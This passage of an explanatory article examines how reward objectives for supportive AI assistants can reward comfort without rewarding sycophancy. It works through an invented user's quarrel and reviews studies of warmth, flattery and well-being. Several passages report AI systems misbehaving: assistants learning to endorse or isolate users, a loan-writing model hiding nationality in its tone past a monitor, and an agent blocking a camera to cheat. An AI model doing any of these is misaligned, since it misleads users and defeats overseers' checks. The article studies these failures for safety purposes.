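If mood is still delicate, each reply is scored as if Maya stays as upset as she would have been without it. Suppose she has a 60% chance of phoning and making up if she is calm and 20% if she is upset. A blunt reply and a kind reply with the same advice would both score 20, so kindness would not raise the score. If the designer instead counts effects that work through her mood, the kind reply scores higher, but a reply that frightens Maya into phoning scores higher still if fear works better.

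Many troubles also have no solution that training could reward. A bereaved man cannot get his wife back, and training that rewarded only solving problems would give an assistant no incentive to learn how to keep him company in his grief.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a target that requires no decision about what the solution is. Their system would try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, whichever goals they actually have. A person's power is

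*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

where *V*(*g*) is the person's chance of reaching goal *g* if they pursue it, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. Setting *ζ* above 1 favours reliable options. With *ζ* = 2, for example, a goal that someone has an even chance of reaching counts for a quarter of one they are sure to reach.

If Maya could reach any of four goals with certainty, her power would be 2 bits. If the isolating reply put two of them out of reach, such as making up with her sister and spending an evening with friends, her power would fall to 1 bit, however content she was. The assistant could earn a reward for calming her down, because the model allows for people who reason better in some circumstances than in others. It would earn nothing for comfort that left her options and reasoning unchanged. The objective also doesn't measure whether she uses her options, so an assistant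 could score well even if Maya kept every chance to reconcile with her sister but never took one. Heitzig and Potham developed the measure in theory and examined it in model situations, not with people seeking support.

### Blocking only some routes

A path-specific objective can block some routes through a person's mind and leave others open. Carey and colleagues describe a precedent from research on fairness. A driver's race might affect a program's estimate of their accident risk through their address. Some researchers would call the estimate unfair only if race affected it by an unfair route, and they might accept the route through the address. Similarly, an assistant's designer could leave open the route by which Maya feels heard and block the routes through her beliefs about the quarrel and her reliance on the assistant.

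Suppose each route adds to or subtracts from the mood of 40 that she would have had without a reply.

| Reply (invented figures) | Feeling heard | Belief about her fault | Reliance on the assistant | Mood | Score with belief and reliance blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | +20 | −10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Endorsing | +20 | +25 | 0 | 85 | 60 |
| Isolating | +15 | +10 | +15 | 80 | 55 |

The endorsing reply loses its 35-point lead and now scores the same as the candid one. Blocking the route through belief removes from the score both the relief Maya gets from a false belief and the guilt she feels because of a true one, so the assistant neither loses nor gains points for telling her the truth. To block only false beliefs, a designer would need to know the facts of the quarrel, but the assistant has only Maya's account.

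The routes may also be impossible to separate. Maya might feel heard because the assistant agrees with her. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to control one thing means little in practice if something else can stand in for it. An assistant rewarded for making Maya feel heard could learn to agree with her to achieve that, so its behaviour would not change.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success in their game with a *shield*, which checks each candidate policy and rejects it if it is deceptive. They count the signaller as deceptive if it intentionally influences the bet and the other player holds a false belief that the signaller does not share. With the shield, the signaller learned to report the number honestly every time. Unlike the path-specific objective, the shield prohibited lying without removing the signaller's other influence.

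With a shield like this, Maya's assistant could still earn a reward for comforting her. The shield would reject the endorsing reply if the assistant had concluded that she was partly at fault, but not if it had accepted her version of events. It might also let through a reply that truthfully listed her sister's faults and left out her own, as long as Maya drew no false conclusion from it. In the game, the researchers could check every possible situation and begin from a policy they knew to be safe, but neither is feasible for open conversation.

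### Penalising unnatural change

A designer can also keep the full reward and add a penalty for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, define "safe shifts" as changes in taste that they trust not to be a problem, and penalise a recommender for departing from them. One safe shift is no change, and another is the change that would happen with random recommendations, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

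The recommender's reward is the sum of three scores for how engaging its choices are, one judged by the user's current tastes, one by their original tastes and one by the tastes they would have developed naturally. The researchers weighted the scores equally and trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could drift towards ones that made their clicks easier to predict.

| Recommender trained for long-term reward | Current tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
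|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender's choices suited only the preferences it had induced in users. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, but the choices also suited users' original preferences. The penalised recommender's higher combined score is expected, because it was trained to maximise that score.

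These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. The researchers also trained a model of the users from recorded choices, which a real company could do, and used it to train recommenders with and without the penalty. The recommender with the penalty still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one without it. Estimates from the learned model put the two in the right order but were too high for the recommender without the penalty, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also falls on harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts will be complete.

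We can work out the three-part sum for Maya from the invented scores that different versions of her gave each option, assuming she would have stayed angry without the assistant.

| Option | Judged by the Maya it produces | Judged by Maya tonight | Judged by Maya without the assistant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Candid | 90 | 50 | 50 | 190 |
| Endorsing | 85 | 85 | 85 | 255 |
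| Isolating | 95 | 20 | 20 | 135 |

The penalty moves the isolating reply from first place to third, which protects Maya from an assistant that reshapes her. But the endorsing reply now ranks first by a wide margin, as it did under the constrained objective.

Carroll and colleagues penalise changes in taste. A penalty on changes in mood would be worse, as a short calculation shows. If *m* is Maya's mood after a reply, 40 is her mood without one and *λ* is the size of the penalty, the score for any reply that cheers her up is

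*m* − *λ*(*m* − 40) = 40 + (1 − *λ*)(*m* − 40)

When *λ* is below 1, the endorsing reply still scores highest. When *λ* is exactly 1, all the replies tie with silence, and above 1 silence scores highest. No value of *λ* puts the candid reply first, because the penalty and the reward apply to the same improvement.

### Approving one step at a time

Some harmful strategies need several steps to pay off. An assistant might discourage Maya from seeing her friends this week because she would then need more comfort next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to remove the incentive for plans of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training considers only the reward for the current step, but an overseer adds a judgement of how useful that step is likely to be later:

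reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to turn out well. It has no incentive to control future situations or future rewards. For example, a user's comfort next week would not add to the score of this week's reply.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It presented a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances with concern when the applicant was English. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model did not learn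 to do this, because the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. When the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model went on to make the loan decision, the model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on what follows from it. In Maya's case, the overseer could base approval on a prediction of whether a reply would help her, but not on how she was a month later. If the overseer wrongly believed that candour harms people after a quarrel, the reward would stay wrong even if she recovered after a candid reply.

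MONA does not prevent flattery that works in a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the immediate reward is Maya's mood, the endorsing reply starts 35 points ahead, and the overseer has to rate the candid reply more than 35 points higher to overcome that lead. Even the isolating reply keeps its score of 80 for that evening. The designer could reward only the overseer's approval, but the assistant would then have an incentive to impress the overseer. It might learn to write replies that sound wise to an evaluator, much as the model that Williams and colleagues trained justified harmful advice as good for the user.

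The overseer's quality can also affect whether the agent does its intended task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a grid world from the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way did not cheat either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's very short training runs probably explain much of this failure, so we don't yet know whether a learned overseer can make an agent both safe and useful.

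When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025, they were concerned with later systems whose strategies people would not be able to follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most cheating and correct the reward.

Short-sighted training can also fail to remove an incentive that enters at another stage. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes an incentive that is absent from one that is hidden from the system during training. Comparing whole systems over a longer period and keeping the most successful can bring a hidden incentive back. If a company trained Maya's assistant one reply at a time but then released whichever version she returned to most often, it would again be selecting for replies that isolate her.

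## Can comfort be rewarded without rewarding agreement?

The endorsing reply lifts Maya's mood partly because she feels heard and partly because it leaves her with a false belief about the quarrel. A designer could keep rewarding comfort and penalize the assistant only for the false belief. That requires a model to learn to comfort people without also learning to agree with them, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily models can do this.

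### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a more caring style while keeping the content, then trained each model to imitate the rewrites. They used supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples and no reward.

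The researchers then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

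Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer running only those tests would have seen little sign of the problem.

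Agreement cannot fully explain why the warm models made more errors, because they did so even when the user had expressed no view. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that models learn this pattern from what people write.

### Advice to people in distress

Users' emotions can also affect models that haven't been retrained. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on decisions that called for caution. In one scenario, an office worker plans to quit and write full-time, with 500 followers, about $75 a month from essays and six months of savings. The user asks, "Good choice, right?" and then presses the model to say it will be fine.

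The user gave the facts in one message, over several messages, or over several messages while also expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation. A judge model scored each of the 324 conversations from 0 to 100 for how strongly the replies encouraged the plan. The average was 12.2 for one message, 18.6 for several messages and 31.5 for several messages with distress. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance, so emotion seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

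| Model | Encouragement, several neutral messages | Encouragement, same facts with distress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

The fall for Claude Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, but the model at least did not become more encouraging. A user's distress therefore does not have to make a model more likely to endorse what they say.

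The score mixes comfort with agreement, because one of the eight items it adds up is a supportive tone. That item alone can move the total by up to 12.5 points, nearly as much as the average rise of 12.9. Some of the rise may therefore come from kindness towards an unhappy person, which a good adviser would show while still warning against the plan.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused the declines that earlier work blamed on warmth. They rebuilt Ibrahim and colleagues' training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version that kept the original replies. If warmth were the cause, the models trained on the original replies should have declined less than those trained on warm ones.

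| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, plain replies | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| Common misconceptions, warm replies | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Medical questions, plain replies | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Medical questions, warm replies | −3 | −4 | −9 |
| General knowledge, plain replies | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| General knowledge, warm replies | −6 | −9 | −5 |

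Warm replies did clearly worse than plain ones only on the general knowledge test, and only in two models. That test required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct but chatty paraphrase could count as wrong.

The two papers do conflict on factual accuracy, and the conflict depends on their controls. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewrites with cold rewrites of the same conversations, so both sets were rewritten but in different styles. Shi and colleagues compared warm rewrites with an older ChatGPT's original replies. Imitating those replies may itself harm a model, and rewriting them may repair some of that harm. The results from training on the original replies show that fine-tuning can damage a model without added warmth, but they do not explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models did better than their warm ones.

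The two papers measure sycophancy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues used false beliefs about matters of fact. Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, language research and politics, and counted a model as sycophantic if it picked the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. Their three models already did so 94 to 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so making them warmer could hardly have raised the rate. Neither test measures whether a model will tell someone like Maya that she behaved well.

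Shi and colleagues also tested rewarding comfort more directly, in a small reinforcement-learning experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PERM's reward for empathy. Empathy on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The share of answers that departed from the user's opinion fell from 3.6% to 3.1%, a difference of only four or five answers in 900. General knowledge fell more, from 35% to 29%, as did the score on a test of whether the model stands by what it believes under pressure, from 26% to 20%. The experiment was a single run, but there was no sign that a reward for empathy reduces agreement on its own. Shi and colleagues conclude that training has to target agreement directly.

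The results with prompts are more encouraging, because the models became both warmer and less agreeable. One set of standing instructions put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where it did not lead the model to agree with wrong claims. With these instructions, Llama-3.1-8B departed from the user's opinion in 22.8% of answers, up from 3.7%, and its empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78. Both figures also rose for GPT-4o-mini, though by less. The models still agreed with users most of the time.

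### Measuring comfort and endorsement separately

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for the two behaviours in nearly 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Two judge models scored each reply on nine features, which fell into three groups:

- soothing, such as calling the person's feelings understandable
- reframing, such as offering another interpretation of events
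- endorsing, such as agreeing with the person's account of who was to blame

Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Instructions could also change them separately. Telling the model that it was the writer's close friend increased both, while telling it that it was a licensed therapist made it soothe more but endorse less.

A model can therefore comfort people without taking their side. But this experiment didn't reward the model for comfort, and training it on Maya's mood could still teach it to take her side when it comforts her.

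In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages. The models tended to give in, but when instructed to prioritise accuracy they tended to become cold and dismissive. The researchers call this coldness the "paternalism trap" and point out that testing only for sycophancy would count it as progress. They give each conversation separate scores for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges what the user is going through.

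### A penalty for mirroring

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a "sycophancy penalty" for assistants that talk with young people. The reward for a reply *y* to a message *x* would be

*R* = *R*_helpful − *λ* × max(0, sim(*E*(*x*), *E*(*y*)) − *τ*)

*E* is a program that turns the sentiment of a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The assistant receives no penalty until the similarity passes the threshold *τ*, and above that the penalty is proportional to *λ*. Jiao and colleagues suggest *λ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0.3, but have not tested the formula.

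The penalty measures whether the reply sounds like the user, not whether it agrees with the user. Suppose Maya writes in despair and the assistant could reply in two ways.

| Reply (invented similarities) | Similarity to her mood | Penalty | Endorses her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds miserable, and I'm sorry. I think your words hurt her too." | 0.8 | 0.05 | No |
| "You did nothing wrong, so cheer up!" | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

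The suggested penalty lowers the candid reply's reward for being sympathetic but doesn't lower the false reassurance's reward. Chi and colleagues' results also suggest that this is the wrong target, since the endorsement they found consisted mainly of agreement with people's interpretations and moral judgements, not heightened emotional language. The penalty is also small. If *R*_helpful were Maya's mood divided by 100, the largest possible penalty would be 0.07, or 7 points, while the endorsing reply leads by 35.

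Another reason Jiao and colleagues discourage mirroring is that an anxious teenager may take an anxious-sounding reply as confirmation that the fear is justified. Adults can do this too. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of people whose delusions grew while they talked with a chatbot, and whose relatives thought that ordinary supportive language had become part of the evidence for those delusions. Since a reply can leave someone feeling endorsed even when it endorses nothing, there is reason to check what the user came away believing, which a comparison of sentiment does not do.

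The same proposal includes a switch that would make the assistant more detached when a classifier rates the user as highly agitated, so it would withdraw warmth from the people who most need comfort. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and say that safety rules must override it in a crisis.

Another part of their plan comes closer to solving the problem. A judge model would favour replies that separate feelings from facts. It could reward "you feel betrayed" and penalise "she betrayed you" when nothing in the conversation supports the accusation.

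### A price on unwarranted endorsement

Constrained optimisation states the aim directly: make comfort as large as possible while keeping unwarranted endorsement below a limit. In symbols, the designer wants to

maximise the average of *C*, subject to the average of *U* ≤ *ε*

*C* is how much a reply comforts the person. *U* is 1 if the reply endorses them without good grounds and 0 if it does not. The limit *ε* might be 0.1, which allows one such reply in ten. Training usually handles a limit of this kind by putting a price, *λ*, on each violation:

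score = *C* − *λU*

If *C* is Maya's mood that evening, the endorsing reply scores 85 − *λ* and the candid one scores 50, so the candid reply scores higher only if the penalty *λ* is more than 35 points.

Shapira and colleagues derive the price at which training stops making a model more sycophantic. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of training without agreeing with false views more often than the untrained model did. The price is

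*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if that is negative

*β* is again how hard training pushes for reward. *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*β* × reward) over the replies that agree, and *m*₀ is the same average over the replies that correct the user. When *β* is large, the highest-reward replies in each group dominate these averages, so one very effective piece of flattery can raise the penalty on every reply that agrees.

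Maya's case has one reply of each kind, with rewards of 0.85 and 0.50, and the formula gives 0.35 whatever *β* is. If the assistant endorsed her 30% of the time before training and *β* is 5, different prices would have these effects:

| Price (points) | Score of endorsing reply | Score of candid reply | Endorses Maya after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 50 | 71% |
| 20 | 65 | 50 | 48% |
| 35 | 50 | 50 | 30% |
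| 62 | 23 | 50 | 10% |

With a penalty of 35 points, the replies score equally, so training doesn't change how sycophantic the assistant is. A designer who wants endorsement in no more than a tenth of cases needs a penalty of about 62 points. The designer doesn't have to know that figure in advance, because a common procedure raises the penalty whenever the assistant exceeds the limit and lowers it when the assistant is well below the limit.

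This objective still rewards kindness, unlike a rule that blocks every effect on Maya's feelings. Suppose the assistant tells her the same truth more gently, leaving her at 60. That reply scores 10 points higher than the blunter one, and the penalty needed for it to beat the false reassurance falls to 25. A cold lecture that left her at 30 would score lower than either truthful reply. The reward for comfort therefore gives some protection against the paternalism trap.

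The limit applies only to endorsement, and the isolating reply may not count as endorsement. It tells Maya that only the assistant understands her, without saying whether she was at fault. If it avoids the penalty, it keeps its 80 points and becomes the best option once the penalty for endorsement exceeds 5. Isolating replies need a separate limit, with a penalty above 30.

The limit also applies only on average, so an assistant could meet a 10% limit by endorsing everyone one time in ten, or by endorsing a tenth of its users every time. A single penalty encourages the second pattern, because the assistant gains most from endorsing the users who most enjoy flattery. If false reassurance would raise someone's mood by 70 points more than candour, even a penalty of 62 would not deter it. Shapira and colleagues can calculate a separate penalty for each message, but they expect this to be too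 expensive at scale and to carry over poorly to new messages.

Their correction is still theoretical. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the result to pick the best of several replies. But Zhang and colleagues got erratic results when they penalised endorsement during training. The arithmetic shows how large the penalty would need to be if training worked perfectly and the judge made no mistakes.

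### Who decides what is unwarranted?

To apply the penalty, a judge must decide whether the reply endorses the user and whether the user deserves that endorsement. Detecting endorsement is easier, but untrained people do it poorly. In Chi and colleagues' study, the majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and wrongly flagged 14% of the replies without endorsement. The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. The two judge models agreed with the clinicians substantially more than the lay raters did.

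Errors of this kind weaken the penalty. If a judge catches a share *s* of unwarranted endorsements and wrongly flags a share *f* of candid replies, the average penalty is *λ*(*s* − *f*) higher for an unwarranted endorsement than for a candid reply. With the lay raters' figures, this difference is 0.46*λ*, so *λ* would have to exceed 76 points to overcome the endorsement's 35-point lead.

That calculation assumes random errors, but judge models make systematic ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts can learn to exploit what the judge misses. Suppose the judge detects "you did nothing wrong" but misses "your sister should have known better". The second sentence would escape the penalty, however large, and training would favour it. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned a similar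 way around its filter.

Judges can also agree about which replies are worse but disagree about which ones exceed a limit. Two human coders in Shin and colleagues' study ranked replies much as the judge model did but gave scores about 24 points higher. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original judge, the average score for calm users rose from 18.6 to 27.9. With a limit of 25, that average would have passed under the original judge but failed under Sonnet.

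A judge that is too strict causes a different harm. If Maya's sister had been abusing her for years, such a judge might misclassify a true "you did nothing wrong" as flattery. A penalty of 62 would then cut the reply's score from 85 to 23, and the assistant would learn to tell victims that they share the blame. Pulipaka and colleagues guard against this by also counting it as a failure when a model refuses to agree with users whose own evidence shows they are right. In training, that would mean adding a second penalty, for withholding endorsement the person deserves.

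For factual questions, the developer can look up who is right. For quarrels, the developer could train the model on invented cases where the script specifies who did what, and hope that the lesson carries over to real ones. Even then, someone has to decide how much blame a harsh word deserves. Jiao and colleagues admit that their standard of objectivity comes from Western rationalist traditions, and that other cultures may put harmony before confronting someone with the facts.

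Pulipaka and colleagues' rules offer a more modest test: the reply should not go beyond the evidence in the conversation. In their example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant can acknowledge the frustration and help draft a complaint, but it should not call the delay deliberate, because a missed deadline does not show intent. If the team leader later shares a message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate, the assistant should change its view.

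By that test, a judge can object when the assistant declares Maya blameless after hearing only her side, even without knowing whether she was at fault. The assistant could say that it understands why she is hurt and ask what her sister would say happened. But if Maya leaves out the remark that started the quarrel, "you did nothing wrong" may fit everything she has written, and the judge would not penalize it.

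## Can later well-being be measured and used as a reward?

A judge who reads only Maya's side of the quarrel cannot know about a remark she left out, but its effects may show in the following weeks. If the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong and her sister still won't speak to her a month later, the developer has information about the reply that nobody had that evening. The developer could ask Maya after a month how she is and reward the assistant according to her answer. How much this would change depends on how often people feel good in a conversation without being better off later, or the reverse. Several trials have measured both feelings during a conversation and later well-being.

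### In the conversation and a month later

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions by adjusting the internal activity of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and the warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved as if they were getting to know the user.

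| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation (0–100) | 11 points higher |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| Mood after a conversation, averaged over the month | 2.5 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | no difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
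| Loneliness and social contact after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations better, possibly by chance |

The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to make an effect larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.

People liked the warm versions a little less with each conversation and slowly came to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings of single conversations, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot in the long run. About 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers interpret as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern.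 If the conversations are also about emotional matters, the estimate is one more for every 11.

A single conversation about a problem can have the opposite short-term effect. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's immediately after the chat, by 0.09 on a combined score, but the two groups no longer differed at the follow-up. Everyone had a chat, so we can't tell from this trial whether either kind was better than none. The result suggests that a dip in mood after a serious conversation is a poor reason to give the conversation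 a lower score.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They compared loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised analysis, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely people use it more. An early summary by OpenAI and the Media Lab had reported differences between the conditions, such as more loneliness among people who had personal conversations. Whether a small effect shows up in follow-up measures can therefore depend on the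 analysis.

### What flattery does afterwards

The trials that varied flattery come closest to Maya's case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant in an eight-turn live chat. Those given a sycophantic assistant ended up about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted the assistant more and rated its replies more highly. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects were larger.

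These answers were intentions stated straight after a single conversation, and nobody checked later who had apologised. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

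People who used the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood after their conversations, but by the end their emotional well-being was no better than that of people who used the other assistants. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, although they had not spent less time with them. They rated this satisfaction 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral assistant, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers attribute part of the drop to people comparing their friends with the chatbot, because those who felt almost as well understood by a chatbot as by their friends were less content with their friends.

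Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems to conflict with the result of Cheng and colleagues, but the studies differed in both their questions and their comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with a reply that criticized the person's conduct, so some of the difference may be due to the criticism rather than the flattery.

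Across these trials, average well-being barely changes whichever assistant people use, which makes it an awkward training reward. Immediate effects do differ from those a month later, but mostly because an initial pleasant effect fades to nothing. Narrower measures, such as willingness to apologise or satisfaction with friends, do change.

### What the questionnaires ask

Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to invent new measures of well-being, and name two established questionnaires, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Each questionnaire that researchers have used or proposed could leave out something important about Maya.

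| Questionnaire | What it asks about | What it could overlook in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Good mood, calm, energy, rest and interest over the past two weeks | That she is content with only the assistant for company |
| PHQ-2 and GAD-2 | Symptoms of depression and anxiety over the past two weeks | Any change, if she was never ill |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often she feels left out or lacks company | Isolation that she does not feel |
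| Lubben scale | How many relatives and friends she sees and can rely on | A quarrel with one relative among many |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How close her life is to what she wants | That she has lowered her standards |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | A lost relationship, if higher scores elsewhere offset it |

Timing matters too. A questionnaire about the past two weeks, sent one week after the quarrel, would include a week before the assistant had said anything about it. Some scores are also too coarse to train on. PHQ-2, for example, runs from 0 to 6, with 3 as the usual threshold for a possible problem, and a healthy person may score 0 both before and after. Luettgau and colleagues used it and GAD-2 to look for harm to individuals that averages might hide. Between 6% and 8% of participants crossed the threshold or clearly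 worsened, and the rate was similar in every group. Without the hobby group for comparison, those cases might have looked like harm caused by the advice.

More specific questions could reveal what general ones miss. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking about regret, clarity and progress towards the person's own goals. Maya might be asked whether she and her sister are speaking, and whether she is glad of what she did after the conversation.

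Asking the user only whether the assistant helped would be a mistake. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice they received had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was the same for advice about hobbies. People may credit advice because they acted on it, or because they tend to feel better after making any change.

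The developer also needs to know how people would have fared with a different assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days, either from an ordinary assistant or from one of two that had personal information about them. How close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. A developer who only compared the personalised groups before and after would have credited personalisation with a change that was happening anyway.

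### How much should the evening count?

Suppose the developer has a trustworthy mood score for Maya that evening and another for a month later. The simplest reward is a weighted average:

*R* = *w* × (mood that evening) + (1 − *w*) × (mood a month later)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. With the scores from the first example, the replies earn

candid: 50*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 − 25*w*

endorsing: 85*w* + 45(1 − *w*) = 45 + 40*w*

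isolating: 80*w* + 35(1 − *w*) = 35 + 45*w*

The candid reply scores higher than the endorsing one when 75 − 25*w* is greater than 45 + 40*w*, so *w* must be below 30/65, or about 0.46. It scores higher than the isolating reply when *w* is below 0.57, so the endorsing reply, which gives false reassurance, is harder to outscore.

| Weight on the evening | Candid | Endorsing | Isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
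| 1 | 50 | 85 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 65 | 57.5 |
| 0.4 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 53 | 44 |
| 0 | 75 | 45 | 35 |

Equal weights favour the endorsing reply, as they did in the first example.

The weight on the evening, *w*, should be above zero. Suppose a bereaved man's mood a month from now will be 40 whatever the assistant says. If *w* is zero, an assistant that comforts him through a terrible night gets the same reward as one that brushes him off, whereas any positive *w* rewards the comfort.

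No single weight suits everyone, either. Another user's mood might be 40 that evening and 70 later after a candid reply, but 95 and 65 after false reassurance. Candour then earns the higher reward only if *w*, the weight on that evening's mood, is below about 0.08. A developer who chose 0.3 to suit Maya would be training the assistant to give this user false reassurance. A lower weight protects more people from false reassurance but gives less reward for comfort that matters only at the time, so choosing one requires a judgement about what the assistant owes people when they feel bad.

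### Three signals for a distant outcome

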